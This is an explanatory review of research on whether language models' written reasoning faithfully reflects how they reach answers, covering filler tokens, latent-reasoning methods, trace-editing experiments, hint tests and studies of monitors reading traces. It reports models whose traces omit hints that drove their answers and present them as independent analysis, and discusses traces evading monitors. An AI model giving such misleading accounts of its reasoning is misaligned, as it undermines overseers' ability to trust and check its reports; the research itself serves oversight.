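Brauer and colleagues looked inside two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, to see what they did with filler. They used four tasks whose intermediate values they could identify in advance. In the first, the model adds a number to a numerical fact, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93. In the second, it adds two atomic numbers. In the third, it gives a letter from a name it first has to recall, such as the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. In the fourth, it solves a short system of equations with made-up variable names, calculating every intermediate value from numbers in the prompt. Kimi K2 got a slightly easier version of the equations.

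| Task | DeepSeek V3, no filler | DeepSeek V3, filler | Kimi K2, no filler | Kimi K2, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | 54 | 72 | – | – |
| Sum of two facts | 21 | 24 | 27 | 36 |
| Letter in a looked-up name | 61 | 70 | 69 | 75 |
| System of equations | 31 | 61 | 18 | 36 |

The researchers read the activations with a technique called the logit lens. A model's final step normally turns the top layer's output into token probabilities. The logit lens applies that step to the outputs of lower layers, which gives a rough idea of the word or number each one represents.

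When DeepSeek V3 added two atomic numbers, the first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both atomic numbers usually still appeared but the sum mostly didn't, so the model had usually found the numbers but failed to add them. In a test with ten dots, the sum was among the two strongest decoded numbers for 22% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones.

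A value can be present in the activations without affecting the answer, so Brauer and colleagues also tested whether it had an effect. As a model processes text, it stores numbers for each token and uses them when processing later tokens. The researchers took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the stored numbers at the dots from the first question into the second. With 100 dots, the first question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidate answers to the second. In 13% of cases, the model gave the first question's answer to the second question.

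They then repeated this on sums of two facts, changing only the first fact. Copying just the 12 positions where the lens had found that fact produced 93% of the effect of copying all 53. This is strong evidence that the dots held information about the particular question and that the model used it. It doesn't establish how much of the accuracy gain came from that information. Blocking the filler from reading the question, as Baherwani and colleagues did with multiplication, would help measure that on these tasks.

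The researchers also tested whether someone who didn't know the intermediate values could recover them. For each question, they applied the logit lens at every filler position in the upper half of the model and subtracted the average over all questions, which removes tokens that always appear. They added up what remained and gave the 50 strongest tokens, without the original question, to two other language models acting as judges. The better judge named the right values among its top guesses for 82% to 94% of correctly answered questions. When it received tokens from a different question, its accuracy fell to about 1%.

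The judge's success depended on the right values being in the list. For sums of two facts in DeepSeek V3, replacing the two atomic numbers with random ones reduced the judge's accuracy from 82% to 39%. Removing every word and leaving only numbers had much the same effect, because element names had helped the judge pick out the relevant numbers. Brauer and colleagues caution that they chose tasks whose values correspond to a single word or number. Their method might miss a plan, or a calculation that a model had learned to disguise.

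DeepSeek V3 gained 30 points on the equations with a visible trace of dots, which contains none of the steps. So an accuracy gain that large can occur without a faithful trace, at least on short problems. But the model seems to work differently when it writes out its steps. With dots, the intermediate values appeared in the same order through the layers as when the model answered immediately, but spread across more positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it, which suggests the model was calculating as it wrote and hadn't already solved the whole problem. However, the comparison is visual and covers only one task.

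### Reasoning in internal states or invented tokens

Dots add no serial steps, so they can't replace long written reasoning. Some researchers have built models that can add serial steps without writing words.

In 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced Coconut, which feeds the output of a model's top layer directly back in as the next input. Researchers call this continuous latent reasoning, because the model passes on a list of numbers that can vary smoothly instead of choosing a token. Training starts with written steps and gradually replaces them with these internal states. Each state can hold far more information than one token.

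Recurrent-depth (looped) models, which Jonas Geiping and colleagues studied in 2025, pass their internal state through the same layers several times before producing a token. This adds serial steps without adding parameters, so a looped model does more calculation per token than an ordinary model of the same size, which complicates comparisons between the two.

*Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) reports that methods based on continuous internal states still perform worse than written reasoning. If they matched it at equal size, the accuracy gain clearly wouldn't need text. The paper doesn't conclude that reasoning needs ordinary language. Its alternative, developed at IBM, gives an existing model new tokens with no meaning and trains it to reason with them.

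In one example, a car drives from A to B at 60 km/h, rests for 30 minutes and returns at 80 km/h, taking four hours in all. An ordinary model writes eight steps of algebra to find the distance. The retrained model writes a string that begins "C AE F A BB D" before answering 120 km. Unlike a row of dots, this string can differ from one question to the next. If the string were drawn from 64 different tokens, each token could carry up to six bits of information.

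The new tokens start with random internal representations, so the model must first learn to use them. Ramji and colleagues show it a question, a written trace, a string of new tokens and the answer, but block the answer from reading the written trace, so the trace can help with the answer only through the new tokens. They then remove the written trace and train the model on strings that it generates from the question alone. After repeating both stages, they use reinforcement learning, with another language model scoring the results.

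Ramji and colleagues report that their method performs comparably to written reasoning on MATH-500 and on tests of instruction following and multi-step question answering, while using up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens. The method adds only a small vocabulary to an existing model, so the models compared are nearly equal in size. This is the best evidence here that a model can keep the accuracy gain without a legible trace.

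The string could still be faithful, like the private marks in the earlier table of invented traces, but a reader couldn't check. The model also learned from written reasoning how to use its tokens, so the result doesn't show that it could have learned this without text.

Comparable accuracy also does not prove that the model needs the strings to reach its answers. Reinforcement learning trains the answers as well as the strings, and the model can use ordinary words again once the string ends. It might have become better at solving problems without the string, or moved some of its working into the answer. An experimenter could test whether the model relies on the string by substituting one from a different question and checking whether the answer changes.

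## What happens to the answer when the reasoning is cut, altered or removed

Researchers can edit ordinary written reasoning more precisely than they can edit a string of invented tokens. Since 2023, they have cut traces short, planted mistakes in them, reworded them and deleted single sentences.

### Four tests from 2023

Lanham and colleagues tested an ordinary chat model of the time, with 175 billion parameters, on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Its reasoning traces averaged only four sentences. In one question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied 0.3 by 0.24, got 7.2% and chose option D.

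The researchers tested such traces in four ways:

- They cut the trace after each sentence and asked for an answer straight away (early answering).
- They had another model put a mistake in one sentence, then let the tested model continue from there. When 24% became 20% in the television problem, the model calculated 6%. That wasn't one of the options, and it chose C, 4.67%.
- They had a model reword the beginning of the trace, then let the tested model write the rest.
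- They replaced the whole trace with dots.

For early answering, they plotted how often the shortened trace led to the same answer as the full one. The area above that curve is zero if cutting the trace never changes the answer, and it grows as the answer depends on more of the trace. They scored the test with planted mistakes the same way.

| Questions | Early answering | Planted mistakes | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
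|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
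| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The model's answers depended most on its reasoning trace in algebra, where the trace also improved accuracy most. On the other tasks, how much the answers depended on the trace had little relation to how much it improved accuracy. On LogiQA the answers depended heavily on the trace, but accuracy rose by only one point, and on HellaSwag it fell.

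A model's answers can depend on its trace even if the trace doesn't improve accuracy at all, because the accuracy gain is the share of questions that the trace turns from wrong to right, minus the share it turns from right to wrong. On AQuA, the trace changed more than 60% of the answers but raised accuracy by only 15 points, so about three-quarters of the changes must have cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another.

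Lanham and colleagues also found that reasoning was less faithful in larger, more capable models on most of the tasks, and less faithful on easier addition problems. A likely reason is that stronger models can answer more of the questions without a trace. If so, their answers depended less on the traces, though the traces were not necessarily less true.

Rewording the trace made little difference to accuracy, so this model's choice of words probably carried no hidden useful information. Nobody can reword a passage they don't understand, so this test doesn't work on the least readable parts of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces. An experimenter could instead delete those parts and see whether accuracy falls.

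Several recent models gain accuracy from filler, so the earlier result with dots no longer holds in general. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses the filler test to score individual traces. It replaces the whole trace with a single "..." and counts the trace as unfaithful if the answer stays the same. It uses a single "..." because earlier work found repeated filler less reliable. This test would also count a trace as unfaithful if it accurately described computation the model did elsewhere.

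### Planting an error and making the model continue

In the 2023 tests, the researchers asked for the final answer in a new turn of the conversation. Jia and Mu point out that a model can use a new turn to solve the problem again from the question. Their test keeps the model in the middle of its trace.

They start with a question that the model answered correctly in at least three steps. They change one step, delete everything after it and make the model carry on writing. In one example, a step says that a girl with 5 apples buys 3 more, for a total of 8. The altered step says that she buys 7 more, for a total of 12. The model can then do one of three things:

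- It ignores the error and writes that she has 8 apples.
- It points out that the problem says 3, not 7, and gets 8.
- It carries on with 12 apples and gets the wrong answer.

On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, Jia and Mu changed a number or an operator. On MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, they planted false claims in words, such as a confident statement that the wrong option is correct. The table shows how often the planted error led to a wrong answer, with the model's ordinary accuracy in brackets.

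| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 3.9 (86.5) | 22.3 (74.8) | 40.9 (57.9) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.4 (55.3) | 62.8 (40.8) | 65.5 (40.1) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1 (38.5) | 2.7 (52.4) | 16.8 (20.2) |

Gemma followed the error more often on the tests that were harder for it. On all three tests, Llama was less accurate than Gemma and followed the error more often. Both patterns fit the idea that a model relies on its trace when it can't easily get the answer another way.

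### Difficulty or the kind of error

GSM8K differs from the other two tests in both difficulty and the kind of error. To separate these factors, Jia and Mu inserted verbal errors in GSM8K traces and numerical errors in a hard arithmetic task from BBH. The table shows the percentage of errors that led Gemma to a wrong answer.

| Planted error | GSM8K (easy) | Multistep arithmetic from BBH (hard) |
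|---|---|---|
| Wrong number or operator | 3.9 | 64.5 |
| False claim in words | 6.5 | 18.6 |

Difficulty raises the rate by 61 points for numerical errors and 12 points for verbal ones. The size of the numerical error hardly mattered, since adding 1 to a number did about as much harm as doubling it.

Jia and Mu conclude that difficulty matters far more than the kind of error. In a regression over 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of error for 0.8%. The kind of error matters more in the table, where it makes a difference of 46 points on the hard task. The regression could attribute little of that difference to the kind of error because its hardest level contained only numerical errors. On two other BBH tasks, counting objects and evaluating logical expressions, numerical errors did slightly less harm than verbal ones. So wrong numbers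 seem especially harmful when the rest of the problem is arithmetic.

The comparison across MMLU subjects is better controlled because every subject has four-option questions and the same kinds of planted error. The errors led to wrong answers in 7.5% of cases in high-school psychology, where Gemma's accuracy was 93%, and in 52.2% of cases in college mathematics, where its accuracy was 36%.

But the highest rate, 53.7%, was in global facts, a general-knowledge subject. A model without the relevant knowledge may follow a confident false claim in its own trace, even if the sentence the claim replaced didn't help it. Planting an error can therefore show that the text affects the answer without showing that the model needed the original step.

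A language model labelled the outcomes, so Jia and Mu had two people label 500 of Gemma's continuations without seeing the original labels. They agreed with each other in every case on whether the answer had gone wrong, and their labels matched the original ones 96.2% of the time. All the mismatches were on BBH, where the scoring software had marked some right answers as wrong. In a random sample of 60 continuations, people found that the error had spread in 24% of the BBH cases, compared with 44% under the original labels. They found rates of 15% on MMLU and zero on GSM8K. The order of the three tests therefore stays the same, but the gap between MMLU and BBH may be only about half as large as the original figures suggest.

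### The contrast with a reasoning model

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, rarely followed the planted errors, even on tests where it was less accurate than Gemma. Jia and Mu suggest that reasoning training makes a model more likely to check its work.

Another explanation is at least as likely. The model writes a long thinking stage and then a numbered solution, and the researchers planted their errors in the solution. If the thinking stage was still in the prompt, the model could have reread the correct values there. The low rates would then be very weak evidence about whether the answer depends on the thinking stage, which is the part of the text that reasoning training adds.

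The comparison has other weaknesses. The researchers kept only responses with at least four steps after the thinking stage, which left 1,603 continuations. They also made the model always choose its most probable token. Under that setting it scored 38.5% on GSM8K, compared with about 85% in public tests, which sample more freely.

### Ignoring an error or correcting it

When a model still answers correctly after researchers plant an error in its reasoning, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model ignored the altered step or noticed the error and corrected it. If it ignored the step, its answer didn't depend on that step, whereas correcting the error means it was reading its reasoning closely, as one would expect of a model that relies on it.

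The text a model writes after a planted error often doesn't show whether the model never used the error or silently corrected it. In one BBH problem, the planted step claimed that "not(True)" is true. Gemma then worked through the expression using the correct value, without comment, which is consistent with either explanation.

Jia and Mu had a language model sort the 15,336 recoveries under four versions of its instructions. The share it classed as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the version. People who read a sample of the recoveries classed most of them as ignoring the error, including 86 of 119 that the original labels counted as corrections.

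A model can ignore an error in its trace and still rely on the steps it writes afterward. In the apple example, the model that ignores the 7 still writes down the total of 8, which it can use in its next step. Gemma ignored 94.5% of the errors in GSM8K, according to the original labels, but the test gives it plenty of room to write new steps, and it may have needed them to solve many of those problems.

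An experimenter could measure what the accuracy gain depends on by inserting errors into the model's reasoning only on questions that it gets wrong without reasoning. Jia and Mu included every question that the model answered correctly with enough reasoning steps, so their sample may contain many that it could have answered without reasoning.

### Deleting one sentence at a time

Deleting a step tests more directly whether the model needed it. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, did this with 16 models, including closed commercial ones. They asked each model to reason step by step, then removed one sentence of the reasoning and asked the question again with the remaining sentences. They counted the sentence as necessary if removing it changed the answer. They also showed the model each sentence on its own with the question, and counted it as sufficient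 if the model gave its original answer.

The researchers compared these results with the accuracy gain. They used 100 questions per model and task to measure accuracy when the prompt asked for only the answer. They sorted the results into three patterns, with two examples of each below. The sentiment task is to decide whether a review is positive or negative.

| Pattern | Model and task | Gain from trace (points) | Steps necessary (%) | Steps sufficient alone (%) |
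|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace helps, steps necessary | MiniMax-M2.5, sentiment | +69 | 37 | 61 |
| Trace helps, steps necessary | Nemotron-Ultra, GSM8K | +43 | 89 | 11 |
| Trace helps, few steps necessary | Kimi-K2.5, GSM8K | +94 | 1 | 91 |
| Trace helps, few steps necessary | DeepSeek-V3.2, GSM8K | +55 | 4 | 93 |
| Trace doesn't help, few steps necessary | DeepSeek-V3.2, sentiment | −1 | 11 | 97 |
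| Trace doesn't help, few steps necessary | Claude Opus 4.6, sentiment | −5 | 15 | 91 |

The two middle rows look paradoxical. Kimi's accuracy rose by 94 points when it wrote a trace, but removing a sentence from the trace changed its answer only about 1% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty call this pattern "scaffolding" and conclude that the structure of the trace helps but its content doesn't.

Redundancy could produce the same numbers. Suppose a girl has 5 apples, buys 3 more and then doubles her total, and a model writes:

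1. 5 + 3 = 8.
2. 8 × 2 = 16.
3. Check: 10 + 6 = 16.
4. The answer is 16.

If an experimenter deletes any one line, at least two others still contain 16. But a model that can't do the sum without writing it out would fail if all four lines were deleted. Its answer depends entirely on the trace, yet deleting one line at a time would show no dependence. Reasoning models often restate results and check their work, so single-step tests are likely to miss this dependence in their traces too.

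Basu and Chakraborty try to rule redundancy out. They suppose that a trace contains $k$ independent routes to the answer, so that removing one step breaks at most one of them. The share $N$ of necessary steps should then satisfy

$$N \le \frac{1}{k}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad k \le \frac{1}{N}$$

For GPT-5.4 on sentiment, $N$ is 0.1%, so the inequality allows at most 1,000 separate routes. Two would be enough to make every step unnecessary, because the model can still use one if the other breaks. The paper instead takes the result to imply at least 1,000 routes, which would be absurd for a short review.

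Experimenters can work around redundancy among steps by removing or keeping several steps at once. Early answering, for example, deletes everything after a given sentence. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) tests whether a set of steps is enough to reach the answer. It also tests each step alone, because some "shortcut" steps are sufficient by themselves, and any set that includes one will look sufficient no matter how little the other steps contribute.

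### Why the step-removal figures are doubtful

Part of the 94-point gain may be measurement error. Kimi scored 2% on GSM8K and 3% on sentiment when the prompt asked for the answer alone. Guessing between the two possible sentiments would score about 50%, so a score near zero suggests that the software wasn't finding usable answers. Basu and Chakraborty tried stricter output formats, got 0%, and concluded instead that Kimi can't answer without reasoning.

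Kimi's results with single sentences also cast doubt on its reported 2% accuracy without the trace. Its GSM8K traces averaged between five and six sentences, and 91% of those sentences were sufficient alone, even though most sentences in a multi-step solution don't contain the final answer. Kimi was probably solving the problem again from the question, which it could hardly do if the 2% figure were right.

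The results for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, are at the other extreme and have a similar problem. On the sentiment task, removing a sentence of its reasoning changed 88.3% of its answers, and a single sentence recovered the original answer only 1.6% of the time. The researchers consider this the best example of genuine reasoning in their study. But o4-mini could see the review throughout, and random guesses would have matched its original answer about half the time. Counting blank or unreadable replies as changed answers would explain both figures, if the software did that. The researchers don't report how many such replies there were.

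During their study, Basu and Chakraborty corrected the program that read Claude's answers on a news-topic task, and the measured share of necessary steps fell from 73% to 3.5%. Their percentages are therefore weak evidence about particular models. The redundancy problem doesn't depend on those percentages, since it affects any test that removes one step at a time.

### How far into the trace the text still matters

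Most of these tests only record whether the answer changes, so they miss an edit that makes the model less sure of the same answer. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured confidence instead. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and read the scores that the model gave to possible answers. They write $LD$ for the right answer's lead over the best wrong one, scaled so that models are comparable, and measure the proportion of the lead that the corruption removes:

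$$\text{NLDD} = 100 \times \frac{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{|LD_{\text{clean}}|}$$

If the lead falls from 8 to 2, the score is 75. A score above 100 means that a wrong answer has overtaken the right one, and a negative score means that the model became more confident in the right answer after the corruption.

The researchers tested three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on bracket matching, simple logic and GSM8K. Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder scored above 96 on GSM8K, meaning that a corrupted step removed nearly all of their lead. Gemma-2-9B got 99% of the logic problems right but scored −52.5 on them, meaning that it was more confident in the right answer when its trace contained an error.

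Corrupting a step did the most harm when the step was between 70% and 85% of the way through the trace. Ye and colleagues call this point the reasoning horizon, and report that later steps had little effect or a negative one. On GSM8K the horizon was the fifth of six steps, so only one step followed it, and the last step of a short solution often just states the result. None of the three models tested is a reasoning model, so these figures don't show that a reasoning model wastes the last fifth of a trace with thousands of tokens.

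Jia and Mu found that earlier errors did more harm, the opposite of what Ye and colleagues found. Errors a quarter of the way through the trace led to a wrong answer in 33.5% of cases, compared with 22.5% for errors three-quarters of the way through. The results probably differ because Jia and Mu let the model keep writing after the edit, which gives an early error more steps to spread through. Ye and colleagues measure the answer immediately, so a late error does more harm because it often replaces a result that the model was about to use.

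### Measured importance and apparent importance

Du and colleagues use the restarts described earlier and leave the trace unedited. They call a step consequential if they can be 95% sure that it changes the chance of reaching the model's final answer by more than 10 percentage points.

Their main data come from small Qwen3 models solving 180 mathematics problems, which range from easy GSM8K questions to AIME. Only 1.8% of the steps written by the 1.7-billion-parameter model were consequential, and the share was even lower with its thinking mode on. Almost every response to an AIME problem had at least one consequential step, which was less common in responses to GSM8K problems. This result doesn't rely on planted text, and it agrees with the effect of difficulty that Jia and Mu found.

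The 98% of steps that aren't counted as consequential may still be useful. Du and colleagues give the example of a strong model evaluating a logical expression. It may need to work out one part of the expression before it can finish, but if it reliably does so after every restart, writing that step doesn't change its chance of success. The measure only picks out steps that the model might not have written, so it misses necessary steps that the model always writes.

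The same caution applies to their explanation of why thinking mode improves accuracy. With thinking on, the share of responses likely to end correctly from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. The researchers describe these problems as effectively solved before the response begins. But every restart includes a new trace, so the figure shows that the model reliably solves these problems when it can write out its reasoning. It does not show whether the model could solve them without writing.

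Du and colleagues also trained language models to pick out consequential steps from the text. In responses with wrong answers, 55% to 60% of the 0.5% of steps that the models ranked highest were consequential, about as many as the noise in the measurements allowed. In responses with right answers, only 8% to 16% were, although picking steps by estimates from half of the restarts could reach 72%. Consequential steps may be easier to find in wrong responses because they are often the ones that announce the answer. In a correct response, a reader has little chance of finding them, even when every sentence is clear.

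### What an edit can't reveal

The television problem shows that a trace can determine the answer without fully explaining it. After the planted mistake, the model calculated 6% and then wrote that the correct answer was therefore C, 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues observed that the model often chose the nearest option when its result wasn't listed. The edit changed the answer from D to C, so the answer depended on the trace. But the trace presents 4.67% as following from the calculation, with no mention of choosing the nearest option.

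Editing the trace also can't reveal an influence that the trace doesn't mention, such as the colleague's guess of 96, because there is no sentence about it to corrupt or delete.

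## Whether the written reasoning reports what produced the answer

Hint tests can reveal influences on the answer that the trace doesn't mention, which editing the trace can't do. The experimenter adds a hint to the prompt, checks that it changes the answer, and then looks for any mention of it in the trace.

### How a hint test works

Suppose a model picks C on a four-option chemistry question. The experimenter asks again, adding a hint that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B, and the model picks B. The hint is the only change, so it probably caused the switch. The trace acknowledges the hint if it gives the professor's opinion as a reason for choosing B. If it gives only chemical reasons, it omits the probable cause of the switch.

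Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, scores a model like this:

$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{answers that switched to the hint, with a trace that acknowledges it}}{\text{all answers that switched to the hint}}$$

If a hint changes 40 answers out of 100 and 10 of those 40 traces acknowledge it, the acknowledgment rate is 25%, and the other 60 questions don't count toward it. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* also looks at cases where the answer doesn't change. It finds that models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue 67% to 76% of the time, and that many models didn't mention the cue in those cases either. Those omissions are hard to interpret, because a faithful trace needn't mention a cue that had no effect.

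Some answers also switch by chance. A model that is about equally likely to answer B or C might change its answer after any small change to the prompt, and a trace that doesn't credit the professor would then be accurate. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint. The hint suggests a wrong answer, which the model is unlikely to guess without it.

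Even a perfect score doesn't necessarily mean that the model itself has become better at reporting what influenced it. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) proves that software wrapped around a model can raise its score to 100% without retraining, provided that a second model reliably detects whether an explanation credits the hint.

### What the tests have found

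Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023, before reasoning models existed. They gave models prompts with a biasing feature, such as a suggested answer or a pattern in the position of the right answers. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a critical essay, describes the design as a comparison of similar cases that differ in this feature. The feature affected the final answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention it.

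In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%.

Young then tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond, using the same six kinds of hint in more explicit wording. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. The five kinds added as text changed 10,276 answers. The sixth, which moved the target answer to position A, changed only 186, and Young left it out of the main analysis. Young used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether each trace acknowledged the hint.

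Overall, 69.7% of the traces acknowledged the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference. Two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, scored 56.3% and 81.0%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a different version of R1 and a broader standard for what counts as acknowledgement could all have contributed.

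### The same traces, judged twice

The companion paper *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied a second method to the same 10,276 traces. The method first searches for phrases such as "the professor suggested". If it finds none, a panel of three language models decides by majority vote. This method gave an overall rate of 82.6%, against 69.7% for Sonnet, though the gap depends heavily on the hint.

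| Hint | Switched answers | Phrases and panel (%) | Sonnet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6 | 35.5 |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 97.3 | 53.9 |
| An answer key appears in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 60.4 | 69.9 |
| The grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 80.6 | 77.7 |
| Someone obtained the answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 88.4 | 79.4 |

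The choice of method also changes the order of the models:

| Model | Phrases and panel (%) | Sonnet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6 | 89.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7 | 84.9 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9 | 81.0 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 96.0 | 75.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8 | 74.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9 | 68.3 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 75.1 | 62.8 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 67.4 | 60.9 |
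| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.2 | 56.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5 | 56.3 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1 | 39.7 |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by one method and seventh by the other, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think ranks ninth and third. Young reports 74.4% for the phrase search alone, but that figure is doubtful because the paper's breakdown by hint type implies about 82%.

Most of the disagreement is about traces that mention the hint without giving it as a reason for the answer. A typical trace mentions that the professor suggested B, then analyses the chemistry and also arrives at B. The phrase search counts this as acknowledgement, but Sonnet doesn't, because the trace presents the analysis as the reason for the answer. For the professor hint, 883 traces were counted as acknowledgement by the phrase search alone, and only 2 by Sonnet alone.

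Young considers both readings defensible. But the model chose B only after the professor's opinion appeared in the prompt. Unless the switch was a coincidence, a trace that presents B as the result of independent analysis is misleading. Sonnet's stricter reading therefore comes closer to testing faithfulness. Sonnet isn't always stricter, though. In one example with the metadata hint, it counted a vague reference to the "expected format" as an acknowledgement. Young had no human labels to check either method against.

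The panel also saw at most 4,000 characters of each trace, or roughly 1,000 tokens. OLMo-3-7B-Think's median trace was 3,818 tokens long, so the panel could have missed acknowledgements in the part it didn't see.

*Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* reports that an automated research system at Redwood Research reran Chen and colleagues' test on 30 models in 2026. When Claude 3 Opus judged R1's traces, the acknowledgement rate was close to the published 39%. The newer Claude Opus 4.8 gave a much higher rate for the same traces, so part of the original result may be due to the choice of judge. R1 also followed wrong hints far less often in the rerun than Chen and colleagues had reported, and this difference remains unexplained.

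In the rerun, all 30 models still followed some wrong hints. This contradicts some of Anthropic's documentation, which described the test as unworkable on recent models because they no longer followed hints. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed them at some of the highest rates and rarely acknowledged them. However, the newest closed models show only a summary of their reasoning, so a reader can't tell whether the reasoning never mentioned the hint or the summary left it out.

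Even when the full trace is available, results depend on whether the experimenter searches the trace or the visible answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched both separately for words related to the hint, using the 12 open-weight models. In the 10,506 cases where a model followed a hint, such words appeared only in the trace 55.4% of the time, in both places 32.4%, only in the visible answer 0.5%, and in neither 11.8%. For GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in 93% of traces and in none of the visible answers.

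The figures for traces may be too high because the word lists include "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which often appear in ordinary reasoning. The gap is still very large, so researchers who judge a model by its visible explanation can greatly overestimate how much its trace omits.

### Omission and incompleteness

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that omitting a hint does not by itself make a reasoning trace unfaithful. They say that any readable account of a model's computation has to leave things out because the computation is spread over many layers and positions. A trace that omits the hint may be incomplete but still report other parts of the computation correctly.

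To separate the two possibilities, they sampled 128 responses to each question. If the trace left out the hint because it was a selective summary, some of the other traces should include it. For a question where $n$ responses switched to the hinted answer and $c$ of those acknowledged the hint, the chance that at least one of $k$ traces acknowledges it is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

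With the professor hint, Google's small Gemma-3-4B reached almost 90% at $k = 16$, while two Llama models stayed below 50%. Extra samples made little difference for these models when the hint was in the metadata or when black squares marked the suggested option. Zaman and Srivastava interpret curves that rise with more samples as a sign of incompleteness and flat curves as a sign of real unfaithfulness.

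These curves are weaker evidence than they look, because a difference between the two hints in how often a single trace mentions them would produce both patterns. If 100 responses switch and only 10 traces mention the professor, the formula gives an 84% chance of finding a mention among 16 traces ($k = 16$). If one trace in 1,000 mentions the metadata, that chance is under 2%, so the curve looks flat. Someone monitoring a model usually has only one trace to read, so the rate per trace is the relevant measure for them.

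Zaman and Srivastava's other experiment tests whether a trace that never mentions the hint still carries its influence. They write $x$ for the question, $x_h$ for the question with the hint, and $c$ and $c_h$ for the traces that the model writes in each case. If $p$ is the probability of the hinted answer, the hint has two effects, averaged over questions:

$$\text{direct} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c) \qquad \text{indirect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

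The experimenter measures the direct effect by adding the hint but keeping the trace the model wrote without it, and the indirect effect by removing the hint but keeping the trace the model wrote after seeing it. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The hint had changed what the models wrote, and that text made them more likely to give the hinted answer.

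So the model's answers depended on these traces, which weren't just justifications written after the fact. But the traces weren't fully faithful. A reader could follow the argument for B and see that the model relied on it, without learning that the model argued for B because of the professor. The result also varied by model. For Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, traces written after a metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

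The program that detected acknowledgements in this study found only 31% of those that people found. Zaman and Srivastava checked some of their other results on traces with no hint-related words, and those results held up.

### Clues that the model has to work out

When a prompt says that a professor thinks the answer is B, the model can copy B within a single forward pass, without writing anything about the professor. But on a hard enough mathematics problem, it has to write out intermediate results. A model could therefore mention none of the simple hints it uses and still write down the steps it uses to solve competition problems. How often it acknowledges hints, whether 25% or 90% of the time, is no evidence of whether the steps it writes on competition problems are the ones it used.

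METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave models clues that let them answer questions they otherwise couldn't. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) found that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the trace almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect this. *Claude, GPT, and Gemini All Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) reports that Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind likewise found traces to be more faithful when a model needs them to complete its task.

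This is the best evidence that hint tests provide about the accuracy gain, because the right answer required both the clue and the written reasoning. It fits the theoretical argument that long serial work has to pass through the text. But METR's monitor only had to detect that the model was using a clue, and a trace can show this while containing false steps or omitting a second influence.

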